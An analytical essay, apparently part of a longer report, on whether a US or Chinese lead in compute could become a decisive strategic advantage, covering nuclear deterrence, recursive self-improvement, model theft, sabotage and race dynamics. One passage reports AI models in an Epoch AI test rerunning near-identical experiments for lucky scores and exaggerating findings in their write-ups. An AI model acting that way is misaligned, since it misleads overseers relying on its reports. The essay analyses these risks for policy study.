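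These advantages don't guarantee victory. A small drone that flies 20 kilometres is deadly in Ukraine's trenches but can't cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. Jamming also stops many drones, though AI can help because a drone that recognises its own target can continue after it loses contact with its pilot. Such a drone needs the kind of small model and cheap processor that China can make in huge numbers.

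### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons limit what any of these advantages can achieve. Deterrence works when each country would still have enough weapons after a surprise attack to devastate the attacker, which is called second-strike capability. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could let a country disarm its rival without suffering retaliation. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) raises the same possibility for AI that can do most work as well as people.

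Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* They told Rodriguez that if it did, one state could gain an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate others, but they think this unlikely. The attacker would have to find and destroy its rival's weapons, shoot down any that it missed, or disable the command system that launches them. It could combine these methods, but would need great confidence that they would work the first time.

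Near-perfect performance isn't good enough. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker destroys each with the same probability, independently of the others:

probability that none survives = (probability of destroying one)^100

- 99% for each launcher: 0.99^100 ≈ 37%
- 99.9% for each launcher: 0.999^100 ≈ 90%

Even at 99.9%, the attacker would face a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation. In reality the failures would not be independent, because an AI model that had never learned to recognise a new kind of camouflage could miss dozens of launchers at once.

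#### Submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar and absorbs light within a few hundred metres, so navies mainly listen for sound. AI can pick a faint engine noise out of a recording, but only if the noise reaches a microphone. A sensor that could hear a submarine 10 kilometres away would cover 314 square kilometres, so it would take about 11,000 sensors to cover the South China Sea and more than half a million to cover the Pacific. A day after its pursuers lost it, a submarine moving at a quiet 9 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 150,000 square kilometres.

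This favours the United States, whose 14 missile submarines are very quiet and patrol the open ocean. China has at least six, which are noisier and have to pass through waters that the US Navy watches closely. An American lead in AI would therefore threaten China's submarines more than a Chinese lead would threaten America's.

Mobile launchers are easier targets because satellites and drones can see them. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, 2017) makes the strongest case for an attacker, arguing that more accurate missiles and better sensors have already made nuclear forces much more vulnerable. AI could combine the data from those sensors far faster than people can.

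A few hundred chips could search images of all of China in about an hour, so compute would not be the main obstacle. But a launcher truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can move 25 kilometres during the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile, so the attacker has to watch every launcher continuously or redirect its weapons in flight. China can also hide launchers in tunnels, build decoys and jam or destroy satellites. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led aircraft flew well over a thousand missions against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, but a US Air Force survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but China has much more land and money for hiding its weapons than Iraq had.

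Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Geist's view of AI as a "fog of war machine". A country could use AI to design decoys, imitate radio traffic and find patterns that fool the enemy's models. Because an attacker has to be right about nearly all of the defender's launchers, the defender only has to create doubt about a few.

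#### Missile defence and command systems

A country might attack even if a few of its rival's missiles would survive, as long as it could shoot them down. The United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, and they had hit their targets in 12 of 21 tests by the end of 2023. Even if a new system stopped 95% of warheads, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one of 20 got through. In space a light balloon travels along the same path as a heavy warhead, so the country has to tell them apart or fire at everything. AI could help it tell them apart, but it would still have to build and pay for thousands of interceptors, and its rival could respond with cheaper decoys and more warheads.

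Attacks on command systems look more promising after AISI's test. If hackers could block a launch order, they would not need to find any submarines. But nuclear command networks are isolated from the internet and have several independent ways to send an order, including radio links to aircraft and submarines. A country can also give commanders advance instructions in case its leaders die. An attacker would have to block every route at once, and could not rehearse on the real system without risking discovery. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, expects governments to connect more AI to these systems, and the danger will grow if they do. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

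AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never makes a disarming strike possible. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Geist and Andrew Lohn reported on workshops RAND held with nuclear and AI experts. Some participants doubted that AI could ever track all of a country's launchers, but Geist and Lohn concluded that such tracking could be destabilising if a rival merely believed it worked. A government that fears losing its missiles may prepare to launch them at the first warning, which leaves only minutes to recognise a false alarm.

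China may also build more nuclear weapons. The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, and expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. China had other reasons for this expansion, but a larger arsenal makes a disarming strike harder whatever lead the United States has in AI, and China doesn't need advanced chips to keep expanding it.

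## Could a lead in compute become a decisive strategic advantage?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that such an advantage would give an AI race a finish line. A race for GDP has no finish line because the country behind can keep growing, whereas a dominated country may never get the chance to catch up.

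The argument that a lead in compute could bring this about has five steps:

1. More compute gives one country better AI first.
2. That AI speeds up AI research, so the lead widens.
3. The rival can't copy or steal the AI, or sabotage the project, in time.
4. The better AI turns into overwhelming power before the rival can respond.
5. The leader uses that power.

The conclusion depends on all five steps. If each step had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all five hold would be 59%. At 70% each, it would be 17%.

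### Pooling compute in one project

In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, defends the first step. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, and expected those shares to last through 2027. But the country with the most compute in a single project will be the first to build a given AI system. The scenario assumes that China pools two thirds of its compute, or 10% of the world's, in a national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20%. China therefore trails by only three to six months in the scenario.

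Pooling compute across companies would probably help China less now. At the end of 2025, Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, roughly twice as much as all Chinese companies could use, even counting smuggled and rented chips. But Google rents some of its chips to other developers, which leaves less compute for its own project.

The AI Futures Project concludes that China's larger workforce would do little to make up for its shortage of compute, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. China has four times America's population and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering, so its research workforce could be two to four times as large. But in the project's model, even 1,000 times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, would speed up progress by a factor of only 25.

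That conclusion is too strong. If the same relationship holds for smaller changes, four times as many researchers would make progress almost twice as fast, which would offset much of a fivefold shortage of compute. But AI systems may soon do most of the research. The number of human researchers would then matter much less than how many AI researchers each country had the compute to run.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

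Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI helps people write code and tune chips, as it has for years. At the other, models build their successors without human help, which isn't possible yet.

The best evidence about the present comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before,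 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. But METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

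If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers much more, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Progress comes from more compute and from better methods. Suppose that methods normally provide two thirds of it, as in the earlier calculation of China's lag, and that compute keeps growing at its old rate. To double total progress, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast:

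(2 − 1/3) ÷ 2/3 = 2.5

Finding better methods takes both research labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. With the same compute, making discoveries 2.5 times as fast would then take about six times (2.5²) as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, and she thinks the current figure may be around ten because researchers use up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic staff informally estimate twelve.

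Other estimates are lower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, considered Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

An October 2026 test by Epoch AI gives less support to the idea that AI can improve itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training method, with 3,000 GPU-hours each. They compared the results with a method recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs to get lucky scores and exaggerated their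 findings in their write-ups. Newer models that already knew the human method did better but still fell short of it.

METR's and Epoch AI's findings are compatible because a model can save a researcher weeks of programming without having an original idea. Anthropic also uses internal models that Epoch AI couldn't test. But if humans still have to choose the ideas and check the results, they will limit how much models can speed up research. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two with the highest benchmark scores, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on its own work tasks.

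### How a seven-month lead could grow

If one country's research speeds up and the other's doesn't, the lead grows as follows:

new lead = old lead + months elapsed × (leader's speed − follower's speed)

A speed of 1 means progress at the old pace. The table starts from a lead of seven months, the average Epoch AI found up to the end of 2025.

| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Lead after one year |
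|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 19 months |
| 2 | 1.5 (copies half of the speed-up) | 13 months |
| 2 | 2 (copies everything) | 7 months |
| 1.4 | 1 | About 12 months |

These leads are in months of progress at the old pace, so they differ from lags measured by release date. A leader at double speed covers 19 months of old progress in 9.5 months, so the follower's new models would match models the leader released 9.5 months earlier. If the follower copied everything, its lag by release date would shrink from seven months to 3.5, even though the capability gap stayed the same. The three-month lag Raschka found in December 2026 could therefore partly reflect faster progress in both countries.

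A constant speed-up widens the lead steadily. Recursive self-improvement could widen it much faster if each generation of AI shortened the work on the next. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes 70% as long as the last. The leader would finish ten generations in 39 months, while a follower that started seven months later would have finished only four. But if discoveries get harder faster than AI improves, each generation might take 20% longer than the last. Both countries would then have finished two generations after 39 months, and the head start would hardly matter.

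A year of faster progress at one company can't settle whether AI self-improvement will soon lead to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) or is another step in the normal development of AI. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Rhodium Group, Jensen Huang of Nvidia is among those who see self-improvement as part of AI's normal development.

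Full automation would also make compute more important, because the same chips would run both the experiments and the AI researchers. In Cotra's simple model, a country with 11 times as much compute and the same number of human researchers would make discoveries about 3.3 times as fast. If AI did all the research, that country would also have 11 times as many researchers and make discoveries 11 times as fast. This is the best reason to think a lead in chips could come to matter much more than it has so far.

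### Copying and stealing the leader's AI

A lead can't widen for long if the follower quickly gets whatever the leader discovers. One way to get it is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A September 2026 advisory from three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) calls distillation the core of Chinese AI companies' development strategies. The companies collect American models' reasoning as well as their answers, and their software automatically switches to another supplier when one blocks them.

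But distillation works only on a model that outsiders can use. A company with an excellent automated researcher could keep it for internal work and give up some revenue. Rivals would have no answers to copy, so they would have to steal the model's weights (its learned parameters).

Copying the weights needn't take long. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at eight bits each. A thief could copy them in about six hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the company limited outgoing data from the servers storing the weights to one megabit per second, copying them would take 259 days. An insider might still get around the limit by walking out with a disk.

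Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that American companies are far too easy to break into. In July 2026 the security start-up Hacktron took over two OpenAI employee accounts and reached the company's internal code. Another start-up, Cathedral, got into some of Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, though Anthropic said the intruders did not reach its model weights or source code. Code can be as valuable as weights, because it may contain the methods for training the next model. Theft by a state is a real danger, because a state has more time, money and spies than a start-up.

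The AI Futures Project expects both countries to tighten security, but doubts that they can stop all leaks by 2027–28. Tighter security also has drawbacks. If a company moved its researchers to a military base and took away their phones, for example, many would quit.

If China stole a US model, the United States could still run many more copies of it as AI researchers, and many more experiments, because it has about 11 times as much compute on its territory. Suppose the theft brought China level, and China then improved at 1.3 times the old pace while the United States improved at twice that old pace. After a year, China would again be more than eight months behind, measured at the old pace. It would have to keep stealing new models to stay close.

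### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A country that can't catch up might try to stop the leader instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

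Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would sabotage any rival that seemed close to using AI to dominate it. The state could start with cyberattacks that quietly spoil training runs, and bomb data centres if the cyberattacks failed. Because every state expects this response, none would dare to try to dominate the others. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers already deter each other in this way. To keep the deterrence stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection of them.

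MAIM is a serious objection to the idea that a leader could extend its lead without interference, but it depends on several conditions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that a state needs clear red lines that it can monitor, a way to sabotage its rival and the will to do it. Security at AI companies also has to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough for a rival state to get in. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Governments could therefore disagree about whether anyone had crossed a red line.

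Sabotage is easiest when a project depends on one very large training run. If progress comes from thousands of smaller experiments at many sites, there may be no single target whose loss would stop it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear programme, damaged about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them.

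Bombing data centres on American soil would do more damage, but it would mean war with a nuclear power. States have hesitated even when the risk was lower. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't attack, even though China couldn't have retaliated with nuclear weapons, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Covert cyberattacks are the most credible threat, and they would probably delay an American project by weeks or months. That could give China time to copy a discovery, but it would be unlikely to offset a lead that grows by a year or more each year.

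### From better AI to overwhelming power

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage that superintelligence might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could do enormous damage to a rival, for example by wrecking its infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but the rival would keep a working nuclear deterrent. With a "strategic monopoly", the state could defeat the deterrent too. Only a strategic monopoly would clearly meet Bostrom's definition. To gain one, a state would have to overcome the hidden submarines, mobile launchers and separate command systems that make a disarming strike difficult.

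The leader would also need time to build whatever its AI designed. Suppose a new missile defence would normally take ten years: four for design, two for testing, three for production and one for training crews. If AI made the design work ten times as fast, the whole project would still take 6.4 years. To finish it within 19 months, AI would have to make every stage about six times as fast. Simulations can replace some tests, but a government would be reckless to rely on an interceptor that had never flown.

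Getting a factory into production is hard to speed up, even when the design already exists. TSMC took more than four years to go from announcing its first Arizona factory to mass production there, even though it already ran the same process in Taiwan. Armed forces then have to buy the new equipment and learn to use it. Meanwhile, the rival may notice and respond. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon's view that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures.

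People who believe in a decisive advantage reply that superintelligence would speed up all these stages, including by designing robots that build factories. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a seven-month lead would equal about six years of ordinary progress. That is a large advantage, but it would rarely have let one great power dominate another. A 19-month lead would equal about 16 years, which is much more threatening.

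Cyberattacks avoid most of these delays because a model that can break into a network is ready to use as soon as training ends. This makes them the most plausible way for a lead in AI to bring a sudden increase in power. They could cause chaos in a rival country within days, but the leading country would still have to use that chaos to gain lasting control before the rival repaired its networks or retaliated.

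### America's nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, four years before the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949. This lead didn't stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control over Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948, even though the country was recovering from a devastating war and could hardly attack the American mainland.

The United States produced atomic bombs slowly at first. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that it had two at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. None were assembled, and it took 39 men about two days to put one together. In May 1949 a committee under the American general Hubert Harmon examined a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but would not by itself make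 the Soviet Union surrender.

The American nuclear monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on American research, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one that destroyed Nagasaki. In July 1949, less than two months before the Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. A government that is ahead in AI could also underestimate how close its rival is, especially if the rival has stolen a model and is using it in secret.

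The United States could have attacked before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. President Truman's government decided against a preventive war, which would have killed enormous numbers of people and might have led Soviet armies to overrun Western Europe.

The nuclear precedent suggests that a technological lead doesn't automatically bring domination, but AI differs from nuclear weapons in two ways. AI might help to design and produce its successors, which an atomic bomb couldn't do, so its power could grow much faster than the American nuclear stockpile did. It might also allow a government to disable an opponent's networks without killing millions, which leaders would find easier to order or threaten. They would still need great confidence that the opponent couldn't retaliate. An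 American president would also need control of the AI, which a private company would probably have built.

### Anthropic's case for a lead by 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States can turn its lead in compute into a lasting lead in AI. It says that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and because AI will increasingly help to build its own successors.

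The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the US government has stopped most chip smuggling, remote access and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains more from AI than the US does because it adopts it faster in its economy and armed forces.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies, which would limit its Chinese competitors' access to chips, punish them for copying American models and promote American AI abroad. This is a reason to check the argument carefully, but not evidence that it is wrong.

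Compute alone would probably not produce the lead that Anthropic describes. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under stronger controls. If methods spread freely and effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the earlier formula gives a lead of about 11 months for an 11-fold advantage. A 24-month lead would require a 225-fold advantage. Anthropic's scenario therefore depends on keeping both chips and American methods from Chinese developers.

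Anthropic's evidence also supports this emphasis on methods. Anthropic wrote in its May paper that most gains in AI have historically come from more compute, whereas Kaplan in December credited algorithmic progress for most of the recent ones. Both can be true if methods now account for a larger share of progress than they used to. The more progress depends on methods, the more a rival can gain by copying them.

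Ding replied to the paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter, ChinAI. He points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that the date has now moved to 2028. He also rejects Anthropic's claim that armed forces could deploy new AI capabilities within weeks, because electricity took decades to transform them, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He doesn't expect China to adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

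Ding also describes an OpenAI team that built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time, its three engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor work by the AI. He argues that if three engineers at OpenAI had to reorganise their work, a whole economy or army will take much longer to do the same.

One of Ding's readers objected that he barely considers recursive self-improvement. The objection has become stronger since METR's report, because Ding's historical examples are of technologies that did little to speed up their own development. But METR's evidence is about how fast one company improves its models. It doesn't show that armies or factories can change any faster, so Ding's argument is still a good reason to doubt that better AI will quickly give a country overwhelming power.

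Anthropic expects a continuing contest, not a final victory, in which an American lead attracts allies, talent and customers. It dislikes the word "race" because there may be no finish line. The AI Futures Project makes the much bolder claim that small differences in how well the US government enforces its chip controls could decide whether America or China completely dominates the future. For that to happen, a lead of a few months would have to be decisive, which is plausible only if AI self-improvement gets faster with each generation.

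### What China would need to win

China could also be the country that gains a decisive advantage, but it would have to start from a much better position in compute. Rhodium Group has estimated how many times as much compute the United States will have as Chinese firms, including what those firms use abroad, under two American policies:

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
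|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strictly enforce controls on chips and remote access | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The United States stays ahead in every case, so China would need to pool its compute. Suppose China put two thirds of its compute into one project, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, and the leading American company had a quarter of America's. If the United States had three times as much compute as China overall, the Chinese project would have almost 90% as much as the American company. If the United States had 17 times as much, the Chinese project would have only about a sixth as much as the company.

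China's chances also improve if rapid self-improvement comes later. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make large numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if American controls remain weak, or by the late 2030s if they are strong. It agrees that China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came in the 2030s instead of 2027–28. A successful blockade of Taiwan would also help China by stopping most of the growth in American compute.

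China would then have to keep its discoveries secret, and a leak would hurt it more than a similar leak would hurt the United States. American companies could run a stolen Chinese model on several times as many chips and soon overtake its developer. China would also have to stop releasing open-weight models, a practice the House Homeland Security Committee considers a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. Anthropic says Chinese companies already seem to be keeping their best models closed.

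If China and the United States got equally capable AI at about the same time, China's factories could probably turn the AI's designs into drones, ships and robots sooner. But even a much larger Chinese force would face American missile submarines, which are harder to find than China's own.

China could prevent American domination much more easily than it could dominate the United States. It might need only a nuclear force that can survive an attack, whereas domination would require enough compute, secrecy, rapid AI self-improvement and a way to neutralise America's nuclear weapons.

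## Is China running the same race, and does a close race change the outcome?

The evidence is mixed on whether China wants superintelligence as much as American developers do, although people who make arguments about a decisive advantage usually assume it does. China's leaders talk mostly about using AI throughout the economy, while several leading Chinese developers say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or something beyond it.

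### What Chinese officials say they want

The most important official text is the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which sets policy up to 2030. It includes the AI Plus programme's target of 90% adoption (Particle.news, *China Elevates 'AI Plus' in Five-Year Plan*). Arcesati expected the planners to bet heavily on robots and brain-computer interfaces (*China's next five-year bet on AI*). VandeHei says officials are focused on uses of AI they can monitor and steer (*Inside China's mind on AI*, 2026).

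Xi Jinping's speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026 is consistent with this. He promoted open-source technology and criticised export controls. China had launched its own international AI body the day before, as Stanciuc notes in *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* (2026). Xi also warned of a "new historical injustice". Analysts quoted in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) connect the phrase to a familiar story in China about what the country suffered by falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. Fear of falling behind again could equally lead a government to spread AI through its factories or to race for the frontier.

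State spending also points towards practical uses, because it goes mainly into chips and servers and much less into the companies that develop models.

But the plan also commits China to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, which is how the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission reads it. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that this reading has become hard to defend, because the planners list AGI separately from "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型). She also notes that AGI doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary, and describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning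 interested but not convinced that AGI will change everything.

The plan's computing projects, which include very large clusters, more data centres and a coordinated national supply of compute, could serve either aim. A cluster of 50,000 chips could train a frontier model or run agents for thousands of factories, and it isn't clear from the published plans which it will do.

Articles in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, are similarly ambiguous. Yu (2026), the head of a state research academy, gives most weight to industrial applications in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*. Yu also writes that AI is moving towards "self-evolution" and that Chinese companies can often match or overtake rivals on key technologies within one or two model generations.

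In November 2026 *Qiushi* went further and warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The *Qiushi* article didn't call for slowing down, and it may not reflect a change of policy. State media had already published a more cautious view in February, when the scientist Zeng Yi argued for putting safety first (China Daily, *Superintelligence development*, 2026).

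### What Chinese developers say they want

Chinese developers are more open about their ambitions. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2025 that the company was betting on three paths to AGI: mathematics and coding, natural language, and multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text). Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects AI to improve itself until it surpasses what it learned from human data. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

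According to Qian, many Chinese researchers think human-level intelligence requires contact with the physical world, so they imagine a different route to it from the one American companies favour. A model would predict what an action will do, a robot would carry out the action, and the model would learn from the result. This loop is much slower than one in which AI writes code for the next AI, but it suits a country with many factories and too few chips. Qian suspects that the chip shortage helped make the theory popular.

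Chinese developers are also automating software work, despite their theory of AGI. MiniMax reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days and fed records of its agents' work back into training. The institute presented its research as a contribution to the government's programme for spreading AI, and neither organisation called its work recursive self-improvement.

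Official wording is a poor guide to what China is building, because laboratories have reason to describe ambitious research in terms of industrial policy and companies preparing to sell shares have reason to exaggerate their ambitions. Public documents also can't rule out a secret project or show what Xi would do if American AI suddenly improved much faster. The Wire China has published the opposing view that analysts have mistaken Beijing's focus on deployment for a lack of interest in AGI.

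The evidence suggests that China's leaders don't yet treat superintelligence as their main goal in AI, but some Chinese companies are working towards it. Those companies could keep China close behind the United States even if Beijing never decided to race.

### A model of a race that rewards risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how much safety competing teams would give up to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

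score = capability − safety

The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the United States has a capability of 0.9 and China 0.6, each knows the other's capability, and e is 0.5.

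- If the United States chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.1. China can beat that with a safety level just below 0.5, which it values at almost 0.5. Letting the United States win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to China, so China takes the risk.
- If the United States chooses 0.6, its score is 0.3. China would have to go below 0.3 to win, and letting the United States win is also worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. China gains nothing by racing.

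The leader can therefore afford this much safety, up to a maximum of 1:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity = 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6

The chance of disaster is 40%. It would be 70% if enmity were 1, and zero if the lead were 0.5 and enmity were unchanged.

To apply this to hardware, the lead has to be in months. A team gains one point by dropping all its precautions, so if that saved a year of work, a six-month lead would count as 0.5. The chance of disaster would then be:

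| American lead | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 75% |
| 7 months | 0% | 42% |
| 10 months | 0% | 17% |
| 12 months or more | 0% | 0% |

By the earlier formula, each doubling of America's advantage in compute adds about three months to its lead if methods spread freely. At an enmity of 1, each doubling would cut the chance of disaster by 25 percentage points until it reached zero. These percentages only illustrate how the model works, since nobody knows how much time precautions take or how to measure enmity between governments.

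The danger also depends on the number of teams and what they know. In the next table, enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

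If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 1, the figures for two teams would rise to 50%, 67% and 67%, because taking risks would matter more.

More knowledge of rivals' progress makes this race more dangerous because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. Public benchmarks and open-weight models give American and Chinese developers much of this knowledge. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement that could make them all safer.

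In the model, a team can't steal its rival's work, bomb its data centres or catch up after losing. The model also treats every precaution as a delay, although some safety research makes AI more useful. Its strongest assumption is that the first powerful AI settles the contest. If being first brings only a temporary advantage, losing matters less and both countries have less reason to take risks.

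### Does a lead in chips buy caution?

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a large American lead. He argued that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead by spending extra months on safety when AI began to improve itself, and could then oversee an international safety agreement from a position of strength. The model supports the first part of this argument, because a developer can take a six-month break for testing and keep its place if it is a year ahead, but not if it is only three months ahead.

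The leader also has to want to use its lead to take precautions. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has announced a goal of global AI dominance but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. In the model, the leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows because it understands the danger. A government that doesn't believe in the danger could have a two-year lead and use none of it for precautions.

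Competition among American companies is another problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have far more compute than most Chinese developers, so the leading American company's closest rival may also be American. A chip shortage in China doesn't widen the gap between them. The US government could require these companies to slow down together, and a large lead over China would make this easier to justify. Without such a rule, each company may feel unable to slow down, even if export controls give the country more time.

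A large lead might also frighten China into more dangerous behaviour, such as hiding its best work, stealing American models or using force. Rendall and colleagues note that governments have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They doubt this would happen now, because most leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. Clear evidence of an intelligence explosion could change that. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to stop a shift in the balance of power, and the United States and China already have a dispute over Taiwan that they could fight about.

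The model shows how a policy can increase the lead and still reduce safety. Suppose export controls lengthen America's lead from six months to eight but raise enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, and that dropping all precautions would save a year:

- before: (6 ÷ 12) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.83
- after: (8 ÷ 12) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.74

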